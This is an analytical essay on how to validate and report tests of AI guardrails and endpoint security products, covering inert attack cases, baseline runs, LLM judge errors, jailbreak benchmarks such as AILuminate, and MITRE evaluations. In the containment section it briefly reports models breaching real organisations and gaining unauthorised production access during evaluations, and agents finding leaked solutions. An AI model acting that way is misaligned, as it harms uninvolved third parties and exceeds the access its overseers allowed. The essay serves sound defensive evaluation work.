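AMTSO normally counts an attack as valid only if it works in a baseline run. It warns that an attack can later stop working, for example because the server that receives the stolen data goes offline, a tool no longer registers with the agent, or an updated model starts refusing.

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 attacks in a suite are inert. Product A stops 95% of the live attacks and flags none of the inert ones. Product B stops 90% of the live attacks and flags all of the inert ones.

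| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Live attacks stopped, out of 1,900 | 1,805 (95%) | 1,710 (90%) |
| Inert cases flagged, out of 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Counted as blocked, out of 2,000 | 1,805 (90.25%) | 1,810 (90.5%) |

B comes first by a quarter of a point, although it lets through 190 live attacks and A only 95.

Even fewer inert cases can reverse a smaller lead. Let *g* be A's lead on live attacks and *q* the inert share of the suite. B gains *q* from the inert cases, while A's lead on the rest counts for only *g*(1 − *q*), so B overtakes A when *q* is greater than *g*/(1 + *g*). A lead of 5 points disappears once about 4.8% of the cases are inert, and a lead of 1 point disappears at about 1%, or 20 cases in 2,000. Adding more cases from the same source wouldn't help, because the inert share would stay the same.

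Whether B was wrong to flag the inert cases depends on why they are inert. A hostile email is still hostile when the attacker's server is offline, and a customer would probably want to know about it. If somebody labelled an ordinary invoice as an attack by mistake, flagging it is a false positive. Neither case belongs in the block rate, but AMTSO suggests that inert cases may still be useful as harmless or control cases, which suits the invoice better than the email.

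One baseline run is not enough, because models behave differently from run to run. An attack that succeeds half the time has an even chance of failing in a single run and appearing not to work. If it succeeds and is kept, it has an even chance of failing the next time, even without the product. On a suite of such attacks, a product that did nothing would seem to cut the attack success rate from 100% to 50%. To avoid this, the tester can use one set of baseline runs to select the attacks and a fresh set to measure how often they succeed without the product.

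AMTSO asks testers to record model refusals separately from the product's blocks. This also exposes a useless product, since its log will show no action. Some refusals are harder to assign. For example, a product might delete half of an injected instruction, after which the model refuses the rest. AMTSO gives the product credit only if it "demonstrably" caused the refusal, and repeated runs can supply that evidence. If the model refuses an attack in one run out of ten on its own and in nine out of ten with the product, the product very probably helped.

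The tester also has to choose the model inside the agent. In the public competition described earlier, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, 2,000 attempts would produce about ten successes, far too few to compare two guardrails. With a weaker model, or a scripted agent that always follows instructions, more attacks succeed unless a guardrail stops them. AMTSO accepts such substitutes if the tester explains what they simulated, but the results then show how the product performs with a model that is easier to attack than the buyer's own.

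AMTSO recommends repeating the baseline after the test as a stronger check. Suppose the provider updates the model halfway through the test, and 100 of 2,000 live attacks stop working. Products tested after the update could gain up to 5 percentage points if the tester counts every failed attack as a block. A second baseline would identify the attacks that no longer work, and the tester could then drop them for every product.

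Jailbreak tests need the same check, using the same requests without the jailbreak. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* describes prompts that begin "can you…". A model may reply that it can help and add some general information, which a loose scoring rule counts as a successful attack. The tester has to read some of the answers to tell whether a high score comes from a loose rule or from weak safeguards.

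### Harmless tasks the agent can finish

A baseline run matters just as much for harmless tasks. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 ordinary tasks on its own and 25 with the product switched on. A tester who blames the product for every failure will report a false positive rate of 25%, when the product may have broken only about five tasks. The tester needs to drop or repair the tasks that the agent can't reliably finish alone, then check the product's log for interventions in the rest.

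The tasks also have to be difficult for a security product to judge, because nearly any guardrail will look usable if it is tested only on simple requests such as weather questions. AMTSO suggests using legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as a bulk export to an approved internal destination, a developer's request to scan for exposed credentials, or a summary of a web page full of security terms.

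Approval prompts need their own category. AMTSO counts a request for user approval as a form of prevention, so a product that asked for approval before every tool call could get credit for preventing every attack, even though its users would soon stop reading the prompts. AMTSO therefore wants testers to distinguish automatic blocking from decisions left to the user, and to describe whether the prompt gives a reasonable person enough information to decide. Running the harmless tasks with the product off, in monitoring mode and in blocking mode would show how much of the delay and lost work comes from the product's interventions.

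If too few harmless tasks pass the baseline check, the tester can't publish a meaningful false positive rate. The tester should then delay publishing the block rates too, since they mean little without a false positive rate.

### Labels and disputed cases

For agent tests, the baseline run confirms most attack labels by showing that the harm occurs. OpenZeppelin similarly checked whether the exploits listed in EVMBench could work. Other suites depend on reviewers' judgement, and their makers have to decide what to do when reviewers disagree.

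AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes how the company checks the labels in its Deception Benchmark, which tests whether models can distinguish real vulnerabilities from code that looks dangerous but is safe. Several reviewers examine each label without seeing one another's answers or the reasoning behind the original label. Disagreements go to adjudication, and a person reviews those that remain unresolved. AWS repeats the process until independent reviewers contest fewer than 3% of the scored samples.

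AWS moves disputed samples to an unscored pool and never relabels them, so a mistaken challenge can shrink the suite instead of adding a wrong label. The rule also prevents a developer from changing only the labels that hurt its own product. But selective removal can distort a ranking just as badly, so reviewers should settle disputes without knowing how any product did on the sample.

Human reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no label errors. If a share *e* of all labels were wrong, the chance of finding none in 100 would be (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3%, so the check is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or some 290 of the 9,695 scored samples. To lower that limit to 1%, AWS would have had to check about 300 samples without finding an error. The calculation assumes that the reviewers would have recognised any error they saw.

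An error rate of 3% could matter in this benchmark. When AWS asked models to prove that a flaw could be exploited, five Claude models scored between 74.7% and 75.9%. If two models disagree on a wrongly labeled case, the wrong one gets the point, which changes the gap between them by two points. With 3% of the labels wrong, the gap could shift by as much as 6 percentage points. The real shift would almost certainly be much smaller, but even a small one could reorder those five models.

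Removing disputed cases can also make a suite easier than the work it represents. Reviewers tend to disagree about borderline cases, and products often differ most on these cases. The instruction "forward this to finance" in an email might be an attack or a normal request, and a suite without such emails provides little evidence of how a guardrail handles them.

AWS counters this by discarding samples that models get right easily. The remaining samples are difficult for models, but reviewers agree on them, so they may be a narrow selection of real code. AWS keeps 5,127 of its 14,822 samples unscored but doesn't say in its post how many of those were disputed, or which models it used to select difficult samples. Those models would be at a disadvantage in the final ranking, which includes one of Amazon's own models. A tester who adopts the rule can reduce these doubts by publishing the number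 of disputed cases in each category and reporting the products' results on them separately.

### A judge with known error rates

Many suites need a language model to judge the answers, and its mistakes distort the scores even when it treats every product alike.

Suppose 2% of attacks really succeed, and the judge correctly labels 90% of those but also labels 5% of failed attacks as successful. In 1,000 attacks, it would label 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures as successful. The measured success rate would be 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the 67 reported successes would be false.

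The correction comes from rearranging the formula for judge errors used earlier. With true rate *α*, detection rate *t* and false alarm rate *f*, the expected measured rate *m* is

*m* = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*α*

Subtracting *f* and dividing by *t* − *f* gives

*α* = (*m* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*)

In the example, (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate. The formula also implies that the measured success rate with this judge will be about 5% even for a product that blocks every attack.

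The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of *f*. If people labelled 200 failed attacks and found that the judge had marked 10 of them as successful, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 9%. An *f* of 2.7% would give a corrected attack success rate of about 4.5%, while an *f* of 9% would give a negative number, which means the data are consistent with no successes at all. Estimating *f* to within 1 point would require labelling about 1,800 failed attacks.

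Having people read every answer that the judge marks as a success takes less work. In the example, they would read 67 answers and keep 18. Dividing 18 by the judge's 90% detection rate gives an estimate of 20 successful attacks. The tester still has to estimate that detection rate, which is difficult when successes are rare. Baseline runs can supply plenty of successful attacks for testing the judge, although the judge may do worse on answers that a product has partly altered.

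Better instructions also reduce the errors. *GuidedBench* reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their evaluation systems lacked scoring criteria for individual cases. Adding such criteria reduced the variation between judges by at least 76%. That makes results easier to reproduce, but judges can agree and still be wrong. The US standards institute NIST, which includes CAISI, used models to check agents' transcripts for unintended solutions, and the models raised false alarms. They became much more reliable when given the intended solution, and worked best with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone.

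A single error rate for the whole suite can still hide serious faults in a judge. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness (2025)* lists biases towards particular models and attacks among the common problems with judges. For example, a judge might be right about nearly all role-play attacks but unable to read answers in code.

### Why MLCommons withheld its scores

This problem delayed MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of five candidate judges for version 0.5 on 921 labelled items. The best judge missed 17.1% of harmful answers and wrongly marked 29.7% of acceptable ones as harmful. Goel and colleagues acknowledged that this was not accurate enough for version 1.0. They tested only models with publicly available weights and didn't name them.

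Across 39 systems that take and return text, the judge marked an average of 20.1% of answers as harmful without attacks and 39.9% with them. The first figure is too low to fit the judge's measured error rates. A judge that wrongly marks 29.7% of acceptable answers, and correctly marks a larger share of harmful ones, would mark at least 29.7% of any set of answers. It must have wrongly marked a smaller share of acceptable answers in the tests without attacks than in the labelled set, which the researchers had built with attack prompts.

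Errors by the judge may therefore account for part of the reported increase of about 20 points. If the measured error rates held for the attacked answers, the true harmful share under attack was about 19%. Without attacks, it could have been between zero and about 24%, depending on the judge's unknown false alarm rate. The attacks probably made the systems less safe, but the published error rates aren't enough to work out by how much.

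The grades have a similar weakness. A system earns "Very Good" only if its measured harmful rate is at most half that of a reference system. At the stated false alarm rate, a system that never gave a harmful answer would still have a measured rate of 29.7%, so it could earn "Very Good" only if the reference system's measured rate were at least 59.4%. No system did better than "Good" under attack, and the judge's false alarms may be part of the reason. Goel and colleagues argue that the judge gives a stable signal and that their grading compensates for noise. Comparing each system with a reference does help if the judge errs equally on both, but a constant false alarm rate also makes good and bad systems look more alike.

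Version 0.7 contained no scores, and MLCommons stated in its announcement, "This is not a Benchmark release". Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that they hadn't analysed the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack, so they couldn't tell general weaknesses in judging from blind spots for particular attacks. They write that publishing comparative results under those conditions "would risk misleading interpretation".

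Maple and colleagues published a classification of attacks instead. It has four main families: altered wording, encodings, open appeals such as role play, and combinations or reordering of instructions. Each attack belongs to exactly one category within these families. The classification addresses another problem from version 0.5, which gave every attack method equal weight even though their effects varied widely and one had almost no effect on average. Adding more weak methods would have made every system look safer. With fixed categories, a tester can at least justify the mix of attacks and measure the judge's errors on each type.

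Maple and colleagues require the next full benchmark to have results that other organisations can reproduce, a justified way of sampling attacks, attack code that outsiders can audit, broad coverage and a judge tested on each attack family. They were right to withhold the scores, because in a table of named models the judge's errors would have looked like differences between companies.

### Results that repeat

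AMTSO asks testers to repeat runs when a model's randomness affects the result and to report the spread of outcomes rather than a single pass or fail. The tester should normally reset the conversation, short-term memory, files and external servers between independent cases, because otherwise one attack can change the result of the next.

Tests of some attacks require the product to keep its memory. A malicious tool may be harmless when the agent first registers it and start attacking a week later. A product that remembers the tool's original description can detect the change, but not if the tester wipes its memory in between. If the memory is wiped, AMTSO wants the tester to report that the test did not cover the product's ability to detect such changes.

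An easy check is to enter the same product twice under different names. Two copies of a Cohere model on Chatbot Arena landed several places apart, and a security suite could also score identical products differently. If two copies of one guardrail score 81% and 84%, the tester has no basis for ranking two other products whose scores differ by 3 points. One pair gives only a rough idea of the variation, so several repeats are better.

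The tester also has to decide what to do with inconclusive cases. Suppose product A stops 150 of 200 attacks, lets through 30 and gives unclear results on 20, while product B stops 160 and lets through 40. Leaving out the unclear cases gives A a block rate of 83%, ahead of B's 80%. But A's rate could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, so the order of A and B is unresolved until the tester reruns the 20 cases or gets better logs.

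### Keeping the test contained

Security tests use working attacks, so a mistake can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. AWS notes that OpenAI has also reported models gaining unauthorised access to production systems during evaluations.

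A tester who finds such a breach must stop the test at once as well as withhold the scores. AMTSO advises testers to use invented or approved data, avoid real credentials and payment details, and host malicious websites and servers themselves. These precautions must be in place before the first baseline run. Before publication, the tester searches the complete logs for connections that should not have occurred.

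Isolating the test environment can also stop attacks from working. If the tester cuts off the internet, an agent that tries to send stolen data to an outside address will fail, and the product may get credit for blocking the attack. To avoid this, the tester can use a controlled server that imitates the attacker's address and records whether the data would have left.

The agent mustn't be able to find the answers inside the test environment. CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution to a task in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it. In a product test, an agent that reads the scoring rules or the list of attacks could avoid the harmful action for reasons unrelated to the product. The tester should discard the affected runs for every product.

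### Outside review

Someone who doesn't work for the tester or any of the vendors should be able to inspect the cases and rerun a sample. AMTSO asks testers to keep prompts, tool definitions and logs for this purpose. It also asks them not to give too much weight to attacks supplied by one vendor and, where feasible, to disclose how many came from each source. A vendor is likely to supply attacks that its product already stops.

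A reviewer with limited time should start with the cases on which products differ, because those cases determine the ranking. In an earlier example, guardrail A led B by 4 points on 200 attacks, with 14 blocked only by A and 6 only by B. Reviewing those 20 cases would test the whole recorded lead. The reviewer still needs to check a random sample of the other 180, since the judge may have wrongly recorded the same result for both products.

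AWS publishes its samples and scores the predictions developers submit, but it keeps the labels secret so that developers can't train on the answers. A developer who suspects that a label is wrong therefore needs an independent reviewer to confirm it.

### Urgent warnings and slow scores

These checks take time, and a tester may discover in the first week that one sentence disables a widely used guardrail. Waiting months to tell anyone would leave customers exposed.

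But the tester can report that flaw without validating the whole suite. They need to reproduce the attack, record the product's version and settings, and confirm that the harm occurs while the product is running as documented. The judge's error rate on other attacks and the results for harmless tasks don't matter here. Goel and colleagues recommend following the usual practice for software flaws: the finder tells the company privately and gives it a fixed period, typically 30, 60 or 90 days, before going public. The deadline prevents the company from suppressing the report by ignoring it. If attackers are already using the flaw, an earlier public warning is justified, preferably one that tells customers how to protect themselves and leaves out the working attack.

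Testers should claim only that a particular attack gets past a particular version of the product. They should include the results for any rival products they tried the attack on. If they tried none, they should say so, because readers may assume that products not named in the report are safe.

Delaying the scores also hurts buyers, who have to choose products in the meantime. Goel and colleagues planned version 1.0 of their benchmark for the first quarter of 2026, but in June MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as a draft release. A rough score can be better than none if its errors affect all products equally. Inert cases and biased judges affect products unequally, and can send buyers to the worse one. Testers short of time should therefore check first for the faults most likely to favour one product over another.

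Without a deadline, checking the tests could also become an excuse for never publishing unwelcome results. Staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the version 0.7 paper, and a ranking could embarrass any of those companies. There is no sign that they caused the delay, but a fixed date would remove the suspicion. By that date, the tester should publish either the scores or a list of the checks that failed. If only the email attacks have passed, the tester can release the email results and list the web and memory attacks as not yet valid.

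## Reporting results without unsupported rankings

Once a test suite has passed its checks, the tester has to decide how to present the results. The same data can become a league table, a list of certified products or a grid of separate scores, and each gives vendors something different to advertise. Most experience with these choices comes from testing endpoint security products, which protect ordinary computers. Laboratories have tested these products for much longer than guardrails.

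### Five forms of results

| Form | Evidence it needs | What a buyer learns | How a vendor can misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | A reliable difference between every pair of neighbours, and reasons for any weights | Which product did best, second best and so on | Advertise "number one" on a lead of one case |
| Tiers | Reliable differences between products in different tiers | Which products to shortlist | Present a shared top tier as a sole win |
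| Pass or fail | A pass mark set in advance, and enough cases to tell a pass from a near miss | Whether a product reached a minimum | Treat a pass as proof of full protection |
| Scores by category, no total | Enough cases and a reliable judge in every category | Where each product is weak | Advertise only its best category |
| Anonymous results | The same as for named results | How much the products on the market differ | Reveal its identity only if it did well |

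Tiers suit a test that can separate good products from bad ones but can't order the good ones. Tiers can overlap, though. Suppose three guardrails block 90%, 87% and 84% of attacks, and the test can detect only gaps of 5 points or more. The first is reliably better than the third, but the test can't distinguish the second from either, so the second belongs in both tiers. The tester can then print a range of possible ranks for each product, in this case 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3.

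Many published tiers are award bands with fixed cut-offs. AV-Comparatives, a test laboratory in Innsbruck, gives consumer antivirus products awards at several levels. The Australian news agency AAP reports that seven of 20 products earned the highest level in one round, and that the laboratory adjusted the awards of products with too many false alarms. The announcement lists the seven alphabetically, which avoids implying an order among them. But products just above and just below a cut-off get different awards even if their results don't differ reliably, so a careful tester would mark any product whose uncertainty interval includes the cut-off.

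MLCommons reported anonymous results for the models in its draft jailbreak benchmark. Such results can't help a buyer pick a product, but they can show whether a whole type of product is ready for use. If the best of ten unnamed guardrails let through 40% of attacks, a buyer would know not to rely on any of them. The tester can also give each vendor the code that identifies its product in the results, and confirm codes on request. Buyers could then ask every vendor on their shortlist for its code and take any refusal into account.

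### Certificates that name only the products that passed

In 2026 AV-Comparatives tested how well endpoint products handle process injection, in which malware runs its code inside a legitimate program to avoid detection. According to AV-Comparatives' *Process Injection Certification Test 2026* (2026), a product had to prevent or detect at least two-thirds of the scenarios with no false positives to pass. The laboratory names only the products that passed. One was Fortinet's FortiEDR, whose entry in AV-Comparatives' *Process Injection Certification 2026* (2026) lists 15 test cases.

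Ten successes were therefore enough, and a product that missed five attacks would get the same certificate as one that missed none. Fifteen cases are also too few to make the pass mark reliable. If the cases were independent, a product that stops half of such attacks would reach the mark about 15% of the time, and one that stops 80% would fall short about 6% of the time. If 20 products that each stop half of the attacks entered, about three would pass by luck. Readers might suspect this if they knew that 20 products had entered, but a list of the three that passed would leave that number out.

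AV-Comparatives describes participation as "broad" and says that very few products passed, but doesn't state how many it tested. It also doesn't name the products that failed, just as NSS Labs left out the names of low scorers in its 2019 test, so readers can't tell whether a missing product failed or never entered. Buyers also won't know whether a product that passes next time had failed before.

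Repeated attempts matter here because the laboratory is offering vendors a private test with the same cases in 2027, before the next public certification in 2028. Vendors will be able to use the private test to find and fix real weaknesses, which helps their customers. But if the public test reused those cases, a pass would partly reflect practice on them. AV-Comparatives doesn't say in its announcement whether the 2028 cases will be new.

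There is a reasonable argument for not naming the products that failed. Vendors are more willing to submit products if a bad result stays private, and they still receive the feedback they need to improve. This argument does not justify withholding the number of products tested, which AV-Comparatives has published for other tests. Three of seven products passed an earlier edition, the *Process Injection Certification Test*. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products met a 92% threshold across 50 attack scenarios, again without naming the three that fell short.

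The laboratory isn't consistent about this. When AV-Comparatives (2026) announced the nine products it had certified in a test of attack detection, it claimed there was "no cherry-picking" but didn't say how many products had entered. Listing only the products that passed is selective, even if the laboratory scored every product fairly.

Disclosing how many products were tested can occasionally identify one that failed. J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* (2026) lists the 15 business products, out of 16 tested, that won AV-Comparatives' approval in July 2026. Anyone who knows the 16 entrants can work out which one failed. Such a high pass rate also limits the threshold's usefulness to buyers, who learn that 15 products reached a minimum but get no help choosing among them.

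### MITRE's results without a ranking

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, publishes detailed results for every participant in its ATT&CK Evaluations of endpoint products but doesn't rank them. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* tells readers that they "will not find scores, rankings, or ratings".

In each round, testers imitate particular hacking groups. In 2025 these were Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for breaking into cloud systems, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group, according to MITRE (2025). The testers repeat a group's known methods step by step and record whether each product detected the step and how well it explained what the attacker was doing. Vendors learn months ahead which groups the testers will imitate. They may also change their products' settings during the test, and MITRE marks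 any detection that followed a change.

Because MITRE doesn't calculate a score, vendors calculate their own. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, written after the 2024 round, warns that a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only favourable parts of the results or switched on settings that no real customer would use. A vendor can also count every trace its product recorded as a detection, including log entries that nobody would have read. In 2021 a single step could produce several detections, so a vendor that divided detections by steps could have claimed more than 100%.

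Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* adds that some vendors choose which competitors to compare themselves with, and include companies that did not take part. Cynet took part and competes with the vendors it criticises, but readers can check its accusations against MITRE's public data.

*EDR und XDR*, an analysis in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, counted a detection in the 2025 data only if the product gave one of the two most informative kinds of alert and the vendor had not first changed the product's settings. Of the 11 products, three detected 89 or 90 of the 90 steps with no false alarms. The median was 33 steps and the lowest was ten. One product detected none of the 62 steps in the Scattered Spider attack but 23 of the 28 in the Mustang Panda attack. A slogan such as "100% detection" hides these differences, which are the ones buyers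 most need to know about.

When Palo Alto Networks withdrew from MITRE's 2025 round, its notice repeated an earlier claim that in the past two rounds its product had achieved "100% technique-level detections delivered without delays or configuration changes". This is better than a bare "100%" because it specifies the quality of the detections and rules out adjustments during the test. But it omits false alarms, which MITRE did not measure until 2024. William Booth, who runs the evaluations, told CyberScoop in an interview republished by MITRE that in the 2024 round "some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates".

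Microsoft and SentinelOne also stayed out of the 2025 round. Microsoft announced its decision on 13 June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed theirs on 12 September. All three said they wanted to put their resources into product development. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, acknowledges that the test takes a lot of work and that his team may have made it too hard that year. A product manager at another vendor pointed out that MITRE had begun recording how many alerts each product raised. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called the evaluations "vendor theater".

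Participation in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations fell from about 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. The decline weakens the argument that a tester can keep vendors participating by not ranking them, though it has too many possible causes to show that vendors dislike unranked tests. Vendors still had a lot at stake in the unranked results. Chelmo (2026), a marketing director at the security company Exabeam, writes in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals* that a good result is a "golden marketing opportunity" and a poor one means months of damage control. Chelmo also describes vendors preparing a "MITRE Mode", a version of the product tuned for the test.

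Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many security staff also struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE has not said which outcomes are better. MITRE could fix this without ranking vendors. Before the next round, it could publish one rule for what counts as a detection, similar to the magazine's, and then report the number of detections alongside the number of false alarms. Vendors could still invent other measures, but buyers would have an official figure to compare them with.

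MITRE set an example worth copying in 2025 when it dropped a test of whether products could block an attacker who tampers with login systems. The attack was too hard to distinguish from an administrator's normal work. MITRE discarded the test results for every vendor, so no vendor had only its failures removed.

### How weights decide the order

MITRE's data also show why totals are risky. Adding up all 90 steps gives the Scattered Spider attack 69% of the weight because it had more steps. The product that missed every step of that attack scores 26% on this total, but it would score 41% if each attack counted for half.

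Changing the weights can also reverse the ranking of two products. In this invented test of guardrails A and B, each total is a weighted average of the three block rates.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks typed into the chat | 95% | 85% |
| Attacks hidden in documents | 70% | 82% |
| Attempts to extract private data | 88% | 84% |
| **Total, equal weights** | 84.3% | 83.7% |
| **Total, chat attacks count double** | 87.0% | 84.0% |
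| **Total, document attacks count double** | 80.8% | 83.3% |

A leads by 3 points if chat attacks count double, and B leads by 2.5 if document attacks count double. If the other two categories share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once document attacks make up more than about 37% of the total weight. Other things being equal, a company whose chatbot reads only customers' messages should prefer A, and one whose agent summarises incoming contracts should prefer B. A tester who doesn't know either company can't choose the right weights for both.

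The simplest solution is to publish the category scores and let buyers apply their own weights. A tester who also wants to publish a total should include the range of weights over which the order holds. If one product leads in every category by more than chance would produce, it ranks first under any weights, and the tester can say so without defending a particular formula.

SecureIQLab handles part of this well in its plan for testing AI security products. It will score protection and ease of operation separately, so easy installation can't offset weak blocking. Vendors must declare any optional areas of testing beforehand, and the final reports will disclose the areas each vendor skipped, so a vendor can't drop an area after doing badly in it. However, the laboratory has not published the weights it will apply within the protection score.

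### Rewriting "the most secure guardrail"

A vendor with a good result can describe it accurately in two sentences. Suppose guardrail A's maker wants to call it "the most secure guardrail". A claim that an actual test could support would read:

> In suite 2.1, run on 14–18 September 2026, Guardrail A 4.2 with default settings blocked 180 of 200 live indirect-injection cases (90%; 95% interval 85% to 93%). It wrongly flagged 6 of 300 harmless emails (2%; interval 0.9% to 4.3%).

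Readers can use the suite version to find out which attacks the tester used and whether auditors have since found faults in them. Customers can use the product version and settings to check whether they have the same product. "Live" means that the count excludes inert cases. Readers need to know the type of attack because a 90% result on poisoned emails is no evidence about jailbreaks. The interval would have to be wider if many of the cases were rewordings of one another.

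To compare A with a rival, the vendor needs a third sentence: "On the same cases, Guardrail B 3.1 with default settings blocked 164 attacks (82%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 300 harmless emails." If A blocked 24 attacks that B missed, and B blocked eight that A missed, A's lead is 8 percentage points, with an interval of about 3 to 13. This result supports the claim that A blocked more of these attacks than B, but not that A is more secure.

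Even a banner advertisement has room for "Blocked 90% of 200 email attacks, with 2% false positives (September 2026)" and a link to the full statement. The full statement should also identify who ran the test and who paid for it.

The date matters because vendors keep using old results. In May 2026 the security company Field Effect (2026) announced that it would take part in MITRE's next round, and promoted its "actionable detections across 100% of attack steps" from 2024. It gave the year but did not state how many false alarms the product had raised. Two years is also a long time for software that changes every few weeks. When a vendor stops selling the version tested, it should retest the new version or stop using the result.

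### Vendor review, replies and corrections

Vendors know their products and can spot a wrong setting that the tester missed. SecureIQLab will retest a product if its vendor demonstrates a configuration error during the dispute period. It promises to apply any change in scoring to every vendor, and it keeps the final decision. These are good rules because they let a vendor correct a mistake but not veto the results.

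Review of this kind still tends to push scores up. Suppose a tester has made ten errors, five that lowered a product's score and five that raised one. Vendors will report the first five and have no reason to mention the others. After the corrections, the average score is too high, and the vendors with the most staff to look for errors have gained the most. A tester can reduce this bias by rechecking a random sample of undisputed cases for each product. When a dispute reveals a faulty case, the tester should also rerun that case on every product, since the same fault may have helped a rival.

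Some disagreements will remain after the review, so the tester should print the vendor's reply and the tester's answer next to the score. A reply such as "the tester used version 4.1, which we replaced in June" is useful to a buyer even if the tester was right to use that version. SecureIQLab's plan does not mention publishing replies.

If a vendor improves its product after the test and wants a new score, the tester should add the retest to the table with its own date and keep the original score. Replacing the original would mix scores from vendors that had not seen the attacks with scores from vendors that had already studied their failures. If the original score was wrong, the tester should mark it as withdrawn, give the reason and notify every vendor that is advertising with results from that test, including rivals whose comparisons relied on the wrong score.

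### Selling the right to advertise a result

Many laboratories can influence those vendors because the laboratories control the use of their results in advertising. SecureIQLab describes its AI security test as independently funded and not commissioned by any vendor, but vendors must buy the rights to use their results in marketing. AV-Comparatives requires written agreement before anyone uses its results, in whole or in part.

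Vendors with poor results won't buy these rights, so the laboratory earns more when more vendors do well. That gives it a reason to set a low pass mark or create many award categories, even if it would never alter a particular vendor's score. Nothing in SecureIQLab's plan suggests that it has done either. Evidence from AV-Comparatives on whether laboratories in general do this is mixed, since 15 of 16 products won one of its awards but few passed the process-injection test.

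A laboratory can limit the problem by fixing the pass mark and the price of the rights before testing, charging every vendor the same, and disclosing how much of its income comes from such sales. To prevent misleading claims, the licence could require every advertisement to include the date, the product version, the number of products tested and the false positive rate, and require vendors to stop advertising a result if the laboratory withdraws it. Critics and customers shouldn't need a licence to quote a score, because a rule that covers every use of the results would, if enforced, let a laboratory decide who may discuss them.

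### When an ordering is justified

The many bad rankings may make the case for ranking look weaker than it is. Buyers have to choose a product with or without a ranking, and leaving one out helps the weakest products most. A vendor whose product detected ten of 90 steps benefits when buyers find the results too confusing to read. The vendors' claims about MITRE's tests suggest that if the tester doesn't rank the products, the vendors will, and they are in a worse position to do it fairly.

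The 2025 data support at least a partial ranking, even though the steps within one attack are related. Each of the three leaders in the magazine's count missed at most one step across the two attacks, which had 62 and 28 steps. The median numbers of steps detected were 21 and 19. A product with median results would rank below all three leaders however the two attacks were weighted. The leaders also had no false alarms.

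A buyer could reasonably shortlist those three for protection against similar attacks. The data don't show which of the three is best, or how any of them would perform against attackers its vendor had not prepared for. They also don't cover Microsoft, SentinelOne or Palo Alto Networks, which did not take part.

A guardrail test could justify an ordering on the same grounds, provided that the suite has passed its validation checks and the tester repeats the comparison with new cases. Suppose product A leads B by 15 points on one set of attacks and by 12 on a second, produces no more false positives than B on either set, and leads in every category. A tester who did not report that A did better would be withholding information buyers need. If A instead led by 4 points on the first set and trailed by 2 on the second, an accurate report would put them in the same tier.

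Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support new testing model* (2026) reports that SE Labs, a British test laboratory, will publish rankings of endpoint products in early 2027 through its new programme, PIVOT. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined. One of these vendors left MITRE's unranked test before joining PIVOT, so the prospect of a ranking doesn't always keep vendors away.

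Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that SE Labs will give its evidence to the research firms Gartner and Forrester before publication. Their analysts may catch errors that buyers could not, but they can't turn a near-tie into a real difference. First place will mean first among the vendors that took part, so SE Labs should list them with the ranking and state how many others it invited.
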